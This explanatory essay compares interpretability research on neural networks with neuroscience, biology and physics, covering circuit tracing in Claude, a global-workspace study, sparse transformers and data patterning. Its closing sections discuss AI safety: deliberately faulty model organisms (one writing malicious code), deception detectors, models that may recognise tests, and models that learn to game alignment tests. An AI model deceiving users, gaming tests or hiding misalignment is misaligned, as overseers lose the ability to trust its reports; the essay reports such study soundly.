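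Removing single units, which is very hard to do in a brain, gave a less expected result. Units that respond mainly to one category of picture were not much more important to an image network's accuracy than units with no clear preference. When researchers looked only at the category that suffered most from each removal, they found a weak link between how strongly a unit preferred one category and how much damage its removal did. Neuroscientists had long concentrated on cells with clear preferences, partly because they could record only a few cells at a time. The result gives both fields reason to doubt that the parts that are easiest to describe matter most.

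Neuroscientists also devised a way to compare brain recordings made with different instruments. For each recording, they list how similar the responses to every pair of stimuli are, then compare the lists. The same method can compare two networks, or a network with a brain. Yamins and colleagues used the activations of an image network to predict recordings from two visual areas of the brain. The network's middle layers best predicted the earlier area, and its top layers best predicted the later one.

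### Tissues, regions, motifs and genes

In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, Olah compares interpretability to the first dissections of an alien organism. He had doubted that the link with neuroscience was more than superficial, but changed his mind because he kept finding things that neuroscientists had already found. For example, some cells in the human brain respond to different photographs of one person and to that person's written name. His team found similar units in CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions, including one that responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to the word "spider".

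His more specific comparisons vary in how much they have contributed:

- **Tissues.** The later layers of image networks have distinctive patterns of weights, which Olah compares to types of tissue. The patterns are a real finding, but researchers had described them before he made the comparison. The method he drew from it, studying networks by their weight patterns as a pathologist studies slices of tissue, was only a suggestion.
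- **Regions.** Parts of a network can specialise, as regions of the brain do. The developers of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, split its layers between two processors, and one half came to detect mostly colour while the other detected mostly black-and-white edges. Again the finding came first.
- **Motifs.** Biologists simplify networks of genes by looking for small patterns of connections that recur. This did give interpretability a method. Units that detect the same thing at different angles, such as curve detectors, have matching connections, so a researcher can describe one of them instead of all. Olah says that this simplifies some circuits by as much as 50 times.
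- **Genes with several effects.** Biologists call this pleiotropy, and Olah sets it beside units that respond to several unrelated things. He suggests only that one subject may hold lessons for the other.

Olah also found a motif from genetics in InceptionV1. In a genetic "toggle switch", two genes each suppress the other and reinforce themselves, so only one stays active. InceptionV1 has units for left-facing dog heads and units for right-facing ones, and the two groups suppress each other from one layer to the next. The network has no loops, so its successive layers take the place of successive moments in the cell. But biologists' standard methods for finding motifs assume that each part has few connections, while a unit in a network usually connects to every unit in the next layer.

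The comparison with genes may be better than Olah's brief remark suggests. In untreated phenylketonuria, a fault in one gene damages the brain and lightens the hair. Both effects follow from the loss of a single enzyme, though they look unrelated. Cammarata now argues that when a unit seems to have several meanings, they usually have a common explanation too. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he thinks that the unit for cat faces and the fronts of cars responds to a V shape that both contain. In language models, he watched units come to detect more things during training. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of the units had one main function, counting each unit's positive and negative activations separately.

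Other researchers are not convinced. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes the claim. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Cammarata and Hilton could both be right, because someone can know what each unit responds to without knowing how billions of connections combine those responses.

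### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic. They compare features to cells and their method to a microscope, but say the cell comparison is inexact because the definition of a feature, unlike that of a cell, is still vague.

A transformer has layers of ordinary units as well as attention layers, and Lindsey and colleagues took the common view that many of these units have several unrelated meanings. They therefore trained a substitute for the units, made of 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, calls the result a replacement model. It doesn't reproduce the original model exactly, so the researchers added error terms for each prompt to make up the difference. They also copied the attention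 patterns from the original model without explaining them.

For a given prompt, the input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier parts, such as 1.2 from one feature, 0.5 from another and −0.2 from an error term. An attribution graph shows each contribution as an arrow. The researchers remove the arrows that matter little and manually group features with similar meanings.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". It might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, but the graph contained a chain of steps:

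1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model name a capital.
3. Both groups activate features that make the model say "Austin".

A shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin operated alongside this chain.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked it on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. The researchers then found the California features by replacing Dallas with Oakland in the prompt. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones in the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than damage alone, because almost any damage can produce a wrong answer, but the graph predicted this one. Some of the agreement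 between graph and experiment comes from the procedure, which holds certain features fixed, so Lindsey and colleagues rely mainly on changes in the model's answers.

The method can also correct a researcher's expectations. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. The team had assumed that it would improvise until the last word. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They found such planning features in about half the poems they examined.

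Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The published cases are successes, and even those show only a small part of what the model does. The method is therefore good at showing that a mechanism exists, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists.

Researchers have since filled some of the gaps. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) adds attention to the graphs, and *ADAG* (2026) groups and labels features automatically.

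In the most direct follow-up, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the Dallas experiment on another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, using the model's own units instead of training a substitute for them. They found small groups of units that link a city to its state, and changing these groups changed the answer.

They also tested how many units the model needs to choose between verbs such as "is" and "are" after a given subject. They kept a small set of units working normally and fixed all the others at their average activation. About 200 units preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and a circuit made of trained features needed about as many. Earlier researchers had measured each layer's output after the layer mixed its units together. Measuring the units before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times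 smaller. The test sentences followed simple templates, so the result may not extend to everything a model does, but it removes one reason for studying trained features instead of the network's own units.

### A theory of the brain tested on Claude

In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers borrowed a hypothesis from neuroscience as well as a method. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work mostly separately. A piece of information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. A person can then report it, keep it in mind and reason with it.

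*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* looks for a similar workspace in Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting from only one property, the ability to report. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated the direction of change in a layer's activations that, on average over a thousand prompts, makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. They then tested whether these directions had the other properties of a workspace.

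In one experiment, researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked how to say hello in that language, it answered "Bonjour". But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. This fits the theory's distinction, since routine tasks such as continuing a sentence shouldn't need the workspace.

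The theory also suggested a new way to train a model. If the model reasons with the same representations it uses for reporting, changing what it would say should change what it does. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new representations mostly undid the improvement. On these points, the comparison with the brain has produced a tested prediction.

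Nanda replicated the core findings on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and is convinced that models have some kind of working memory. In his part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), he explains this memory without neuroscience. To calculate (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass, a network has to hold the 7 somewhere, and a standard format is efficient if many circuits need to read it. He doesn't judge whether this memory is like a global workspace, and he warns against reading too much into predictions that people match to results afterwards. This warning applies less to the training experiment, because the theory led the researchers to design it.

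### Where networks and brains differ

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. In the same collection they also list several differences from the brain:

- Information enters the brain's workspace suddenly and completely or not at all. Claude settles on one reading of ambiguous evidence in a similar way, but nobody has fully demonstrated the effect.
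- People can hold three or four things in mind. Claude's workspace can contain about 25 active concepts, although many of these overlap and may amount to about six separate ideas.
- The theory predicts that the brain has cells with long connections dedicated to the workspace. In Claude, the same units carry workspace information and everything else.
- The brain keeps information active by passing signals round in loops, which a transformer largely lacks.

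Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of its own past. These differences make it risky to infer that Claude shares a particular property with the brain just because it shares some others. They don't undermine the Spanish experiment, which is about what the representations do.

Accurate predictions of brain activity don't remove this risk. Brain-Score, a public ranking, grades networks by how well they predict recordings from brains. The Transmitter's *Trading places* objects that predicting brain activity is different from explaining it. The drug L-dopa relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and can also cause headaches, so headaches might help predict which patients improve. But the headaches don't cause the improvement, and treating them wouldn't bring the Parkinson's symptoms back. Similarly, a network's activations might predict a brain area's activity without arising from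 a similar mechanism.

### Neuroscience tested on a microprocessor

Nobody fully understands how a brain works, so it is hard to tell whether the methods of neuroscience give correct answers. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried them on a system that people designed and understand completely. The system was the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles. They used a simulation of all 3,510 of its transistors and studied three "behaviours", which were the start-up of the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

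| Method | What it suggested | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Map all the connections | There are several types of transistor | There is one physical type |
| Destroy one transistor at a time | Some transistors are specific to one game | They do simple jobs, such as adding |
| Match activity to screen brightness | Some transistors are tuned to brightness | They have no direct link to brightness |
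| Average the activity in each region | The regions have rhythms like a brain's | The rhythms are by-products |
| Predict one region's activity from another's | In *Pitfall*, the accumulator doesn't affect the registers | It does |
| Reduce all the activity to six signals | Some signals match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | These are real, but explain little about how the chip computes |

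Destroying a transistor had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. Destroying any of the rest stopped only one or two games, so a neuroscientist might have concluded that some transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong*. Some methods found true facts, such as the influence of the registers on the accumulator, where the chip holds intermediate results. But none led to the account that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

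The chip was built rather than grown, and every part had a purpose, but the methods still gave misleading answers about it. The difficulty of understanding a network therefore can't come only from the way training produces it. Part of the problem was the choice of task, since starting a game uses much of the chip at once. Jonas and Kording say that destroying transistors would have taught them more if the chip had repeated a single operation. Interpretability researchers can choose such narrow tasks, as Nanda and colleagues did with modular addition and Lindsey and colleagues did with state capitals.

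Interpretability research has also produced false discoveries. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of places it tested. If a test wrongly flags one place in a thousand, it will flag about 60 in a scan of 60,000. Méloux and colleagues report that several popular interpretability methods, including some that intervene on the network, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. An untrained network is therefore a useful control.

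### What complete access adds

One reply is that researchers have complete access to networks but not to brains. Barrett and colleagues point out that researchers can also remove any part of a network and look up every example it was trained on. They can run the same input again and get the same activations.

But Jonas and Kording had most of these advantages too. Their simulation recorded every transistor, behaved identically each time and allowed any intervention. They concluded that unlimited data doesn't produce understanding by itself.

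Networks also have an advantage over the chip because a unit's activation can change slightly, whereas a transistor is either on or off. Researchers can therefore calculate how a small change in each unit would affect the answer. Arora and colleagues estimated every unit's influence this way with a single backward pass through a linear approximation of the model, instead of removing the units one by one.

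Combinations of units are harder to study. *Trading places* cites proofs that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit completely grows exponentially with the number of units. A set of 20 units has about a million possible combinations to remove, and a set of 300 has more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A trained network need not be the worst case, and researchers did work out the circuits for modular addition. *Trading places* also warns that an intervention can change a behaviour through parts that don't normally produce it. Researchers' access to networks does let them test an explanation of a network far more thoroughly than an explanation of a brain, but they still have to come up with the explanation.

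### Are networks model organisms?

Biologists use model organisms, such as mice and fruit flies, to learn about other species. Some neuroscientists now describe neural networks as model organisms for studying the brain. In *Reserve the term ‘model organism’ for biological systems* (The Transmitter, 2026), the psychologist Marc Coutanche objects that this usage could distort funding and overlooks how much a shared evolutionary history explains.

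The eye shows why that history matters. Mice with a fault in the gene Pax6 have unusually small eyes, and people with a fault in the same gene are often born without an iris. Researchers could expect to learn about human eyes from the mouse gene because both species inherited it from a common ancestor. A network and a brain have no common ancestor. If both detect edges, it may be because edges are useful to any visual system, but that gives little reason to expect other similarities. Coutanche seems right that each inference from a network to a brain needs its own evidence.

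The objection is weaker for inferences from one network to another. AI safety researchers use "model organism" for a network that they deliberately train to have a fault so that they can study the fault. The workspace researchers examined two such networks, one of which would write malicious code. A model organism often starts as a copy of an ordinary model's weights, which is close to literal descent. But a fault that researchers introduce deliberately may work differently from one that arises by accident in ordinary training.

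Jonas and Kording also called their chip a model organism, but they wanted to test their methods against a known answer, which doesn't require shared ancestry. Networks compiled by Tracr serve the same purpose in interpretability.

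## What each picture recommends to interpretability

The analogies with anatomy and neuroscience lead researchers to catalogue a network's parts. The physics analogy suggests looking for laws that connect a few summary quantities, and the analogies with embryology and evolution suggest studying how mechanisms form. A fourth program constrains training so that the resulting network is easier to interpret. These programs fail in different ways because they measure different things.

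| Program | What it measures | What it can predict | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue the parts | Features and their connections | How an answer changes when a researcher alters a part | The answer doesn't change as predicted |
| Find laws | Summary quantities, such as the loss | How a larger model or a new setting will perform | Measurements depart from the law |
| Study formation | When a structure appears, and under what conditions | Which change to training will produce or prevent it | The structure forms regardless |
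| Constrain training | The size of circuits, and the network's ability | How a readable network will behave on new inputs | Circuits stay tangled, or the network is too weak to be useful |

### Cataloguing parts

In the Dallas experiment, researchers used a graph of Claude's features to change its answer to "Sacramento", which shows that a catalogue of features can help people alter a model's output. Simon and colleagues still call this kind of interpretability largely qualitative, because people have to judge what each feature means. They think this is natural, since meaningful categories are hard to describe mathematically.

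They also list four assumptions that researchers often make without stating them:

- Features correspond to directions in a layer's activations.
- Each feature or circuit occupies particular parts of the network.
- Each one matters for only a small share of inputs.
- Complicated computations consist of simpler ones.

The second assumption is probably the most important for a catalogue. If every part of a network contributed a little to every answer, a list of parts would be hardly more useful than a list of weights. Experiments support these assumptions in particular cases, but nobody has derived them from how training works. The program could therefore fail gradually, with researchers naming millions of features without getting better at predicting what a model will do.

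### Laws for a few quantities

Simon and colleagues call the physics program "learning mechanics". They want a theory that starts from the equations of training, has explicit limits on where it applies, and makes numerical predictions, mostly about summary quantities. They name ten open problems they expect such a theory to solve within a decade. One is to calculate scaling-law exponents before training any models, which they consider a decisive test for any explanation of those laws.

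Critics object that an average can't be used to predict a failure triggered by one odd sentence. Suppose one prompt in a million gets a chatbot to give dangerous instructions, and a safety update raises the loss on those instructions by 10. The average loss over all prompts rises by only 0.00001, so anyone watching the average would miss both the danger and the repair. Similarly, the average stress in a steel plate doesn't show where the plate will crack, because cracks start at notches, where the stress is much higher.

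The objection holds for averages, but physics also provides quantities for individual cases. The susceptibilities in the embryology study describe single tokens, and Simon and colleagues mention methods that use the neural tangent kernel to estimate which training examples influenced a particular output. In both cases, however, a researcher has to choose which token or output to examine and cannot list every odd sentence in advance.

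### Choosing data to produce a structure

According to a well-known saying, "nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution". Simon and colleagues hope that a theory of training can play the same role in interpretability. For example, a structure left over from early training makes sense only to someone who knows the network's history. The best way to test a historical explanation of this kind is to change the training conditions and see whether the structure changes as expected.

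Wang and Murfet (2026), of the research organisation Timaeus, do this in *Patterning*. They treat interpretability as a problem that researchers can run in reverse. Instead of asking what structure a network has, they choose a structure and calculate which training data would produce it. For small changes, they use the relation

change in structure = susceptibility × change in data

Susceptibility here estimates how much a part of the network would respond if training gave a piece of text slightly more weight. Many changes in the data could produce the same change in structure, so the method uses the smallest. Suppose a circuit responds with strength 3 to one kind of text and strength 1 to another, and the target is a change of 1. The method adds a weight of 0.3 to the first kind and 0.1 to the second, since 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1. The first kind gets more weight because the circuit responds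 to it more strongly.

Wang and Murfet first tried this on the 3-million-weight language model from the embryology study. They used the susceptibilities to identify repeated sequences as the text that drives the induction circuit. They then trained four models at each of four settings, in which the tokens in these sequences counted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as usual. At 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At 2 and 4, the heads formed earlier and worked more strongly, and the models at 4 often had three of them instead of the usual one or two. In smaller checks, Wang and Murfet stunted the "spacing fin" and grew a similar fin for delimiters, the characters that separate items in text or code.

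The result for induction heads is not very surprising, since training can't reward a network for predicting repetitions if the loss ignores them. A second experiment is more impressive. It trained small transformers to judge whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested, as `(())` is and `())(` is not. The training data left out sequences like `())(`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A network could therefore get every training example right by either checking the nesting or comparing the two totals. The left-out sequences show which rule it learned, because only a network that checks nesting rejects them. Accuracy on these sequences averaged 31% over 100 networks.

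Both rules have a loss of zero on the training data, so under the free energy formula the one with the lower learning coefficient, λ, is more probable. With 1,000 data points, raising one rule's λ by 1 makes that rule about 1,000 times less probable. Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that raise λ for one rule but not the other. Sequences such as `(())))`, which would be correct without the last two brackets, raised λ for the nesting rule. With more of these in the training data, all 100 new networks learned to compare totals, and average accuracy on the left-out sequences fell to 0.4%.

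Another set of examples was meant to raise λ for the totals rule. Average accuracy rose to 49.7%, as the method predicted, but not for the predicted reason, since measured λ fell for both rules, and much further for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data were too large for a formula that is exact only for very small changes.

Wang and Murfet added only examples that both rules label the same way. The networks therefore switched rules without seeing any example on which the rules disagree, and a developer who checked the labels would have found nothing wrong. This is good evidence that data can shape a network's mechanisms in ways that ordinary test scores don't reveal.

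To use the method this way, however, researchers need to measure networks that already follow each rule, and nobody has a chatbot with certifiably good goals to measure. The method also assumes that SGD tends to find the solutions that Bayesian theory favours, which Wang and Murfet call a hypothesis. They compare their method to morphogens, chemicals in an embryo that steer cells towards one type or another. A small dose can have a large effect if it comes at the right time, but Wang and Murfet set the data once, before training began, so they have not yet tested the effect of timing.

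### Training networks to be readable

Patterning changes which mechanisms form, but the mechanisms may still be hard to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to make mechanisms simpler by limiting the number of connections. After each training step, the program sets all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. It tightens the limit gradually, until about 1 weight in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. Nobody chooses which weights remain or what they do, so these networks are still grown, but within a tighter constraint.

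The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to end quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each choice, they searched for the smallest circuit that could make it with every other part of the model fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

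The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, and understanding it allowed Gao and colleagues to predict a kind of failure that an averaged loss would hide. The circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two among 100 give 0.02, less than the 0.05 that a single bracket gives among 20. The researchers therefore expected the model to close a long nested list with only one bracket, and it did. They could also cause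 an error by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake with long lists.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Making a model sparser without making it larger reduces its ability. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is more capable and easier to read, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They conclude that this method won't produce a readable version of the most capable models. Even in the small models, explaining a circuit took a researcher about a day, and they chose the three circuits they explained because these looked simple.

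Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

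*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and looks for the meaning of single weights. It reports that a large fraction of the weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike those in dense models. That fraction includes the zeros, which are trivial to explain and make up nearly all of a very sparse network. The paper also reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained, which is more informative.

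Training sparse networks can still be useful even if ordinary networks already have mostly readable units, as Cammarata claims. His evidence concerns what units respond to, and sparsity mainly simplifies the connections between them.

### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues propose that scientists study neural networks at three levels. Learning mechanics would be the physics, interpretability would be the biology, and the psychology would cover a model's abilities, personality and goals. They think all three are probably necessary and that interpretability connects the other two. Learning mechanics alone is too low-level to explain what a feature means, and interpretability needs firmer foundations, which a theory of training could provide.

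There is good evidence that the physics and the biology connect. Researchers discovered induction heads, and the circles that networks use for modular addition, by examining trained networks. Theorists then worked out why training produces them. Wang and Murfet also cite a comparison by Gordon and colleagues (2026), who grouped tokens by susceptibility in a language model with 14 million weights. Half of the groups matched features that a standard interpretability method had found in a related model with 70 million weights. That agreement is far from complete, but the two methods start from quite different measurements, and the models differ in size.

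Some results also connect the biology with the psychology. The circuit for famous names explains some cases where Claude makes up facts, and training Claude to state ethical principles changed both its internal representations and its behaviour.

The bracket experiment comes closest to joining all three levels. Wang and Murfet used a quantity from the theory to choose data, the data determined which rule the network learned, and the rule determined how it treated unfamiliar sequences. But sorting brackets barely counts as psychology, and the researchers knew both rules beforehand. Researchers have yet to do the same for a chatbot's honesty or goals. For now, the three levels are a reasonable plan, with demonstrated links between some adjacent levels.

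### Full explanations and useful tools

Simon and colleagues also note a recent split among interpretability researchers. An ambitious camp wants a full scientific explanation of how networks work, while a pragmatic camp mostly wants ways to intervene in particular cases.

The two camps would judge the same result differently. Suppose a tool flags 99% of a model's deceptive answers and 0.1% of its honest ones. Among a million answers, 100 of them deceptive, it would flag 99 of the deceptive ones and about 1,000 honest ones. A company could have people check all the flagged answers, and the tool would be worth having even if nobody knew how it worked. Researchers in the ambitious camp would want to know why it missed one deceptive answer, and whether it would work at all on the next model.

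Work on sparse models could serve either aim. Gao and colleagues hope to build a series of readable models up to the ability of GPT-3. Researchers might learn from the circuits in these models what to look for in stronger ones. Gao and colleagues also suggest a less demanding option, pairing a sparse model with a leading model only on a narrow subject, such as deception or refusing requests. They concede that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If so, the plan to build a series of readable models would fail, but tools for narrow subjects might still work.

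The pragmatic camp seems right about what can help soonest. But researchers measure a tool's error rate on examples they already have, and networks that agree on familiar inputs can differ widely on unfamiliar ones. Explaining the mechanism would give some idea of where the tool will stop working, as it did for the bracket circuit.

### Bridges and medicines

Whether anyone can explain a system in advance also affects how people make sure it is safe. Engineers can certify a bridge before anyone crosses it. They calculate the load at which it would fail from its design and the known strength of steel, and they permit only a fraction of that load. Doctors can't calculate a new drug's effects from its chemical structure, so they rely on trials and then keep monitoring patients. The monitoring is necessary because small trials can miss rare side effects. If a side effect occurs in one patient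 in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has about a 74% chance of including no cases.

Only the medical approach is open to AI now. No one can take a large model's architecture, data and learning rule and calculate that it won't deceive its users. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, accordingly relies mostly on experience, tests and monitoring. One of its main claims is that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, where misalignment means pursuing things the developers didn't intend. Anthropic gives four reasons:

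- its experience with earlier models;
- its experience with training processes that people designed to be adversarial;
- an examination of how it trained these particular models;
- tests of the finished models.

Anthropic says the third reason, which comes closest to certifying a design, makes such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely", while the first and last reasons, which rest on observing models, make it "unlikely".

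Two of the limitations the report lists are less of a problem in medicine. Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, whereas a drug's chemistry is the same inside and outside a trial. Abilities and tendencies might also change suddenly with scale, so experience with earlier models may be a poor guide to larger ones.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July 2026 was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training.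 They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

This is like judging a bridge safe because only bicycles use it. The judgement may be correct, but it has to be made again whenever the traffic gets heavier, and AI models are quickly becoming more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) reached a similar conclusion about the risk from AI systems that speed up AI research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

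Monitoring also works better when outsiders can check the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access to private data but removed from the published version most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

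Medical trials have a further advantage, because doctors can agree beforehand on what counts as recovery. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether a good score comes from a well-behaved model or from one that learned during training to game the test.
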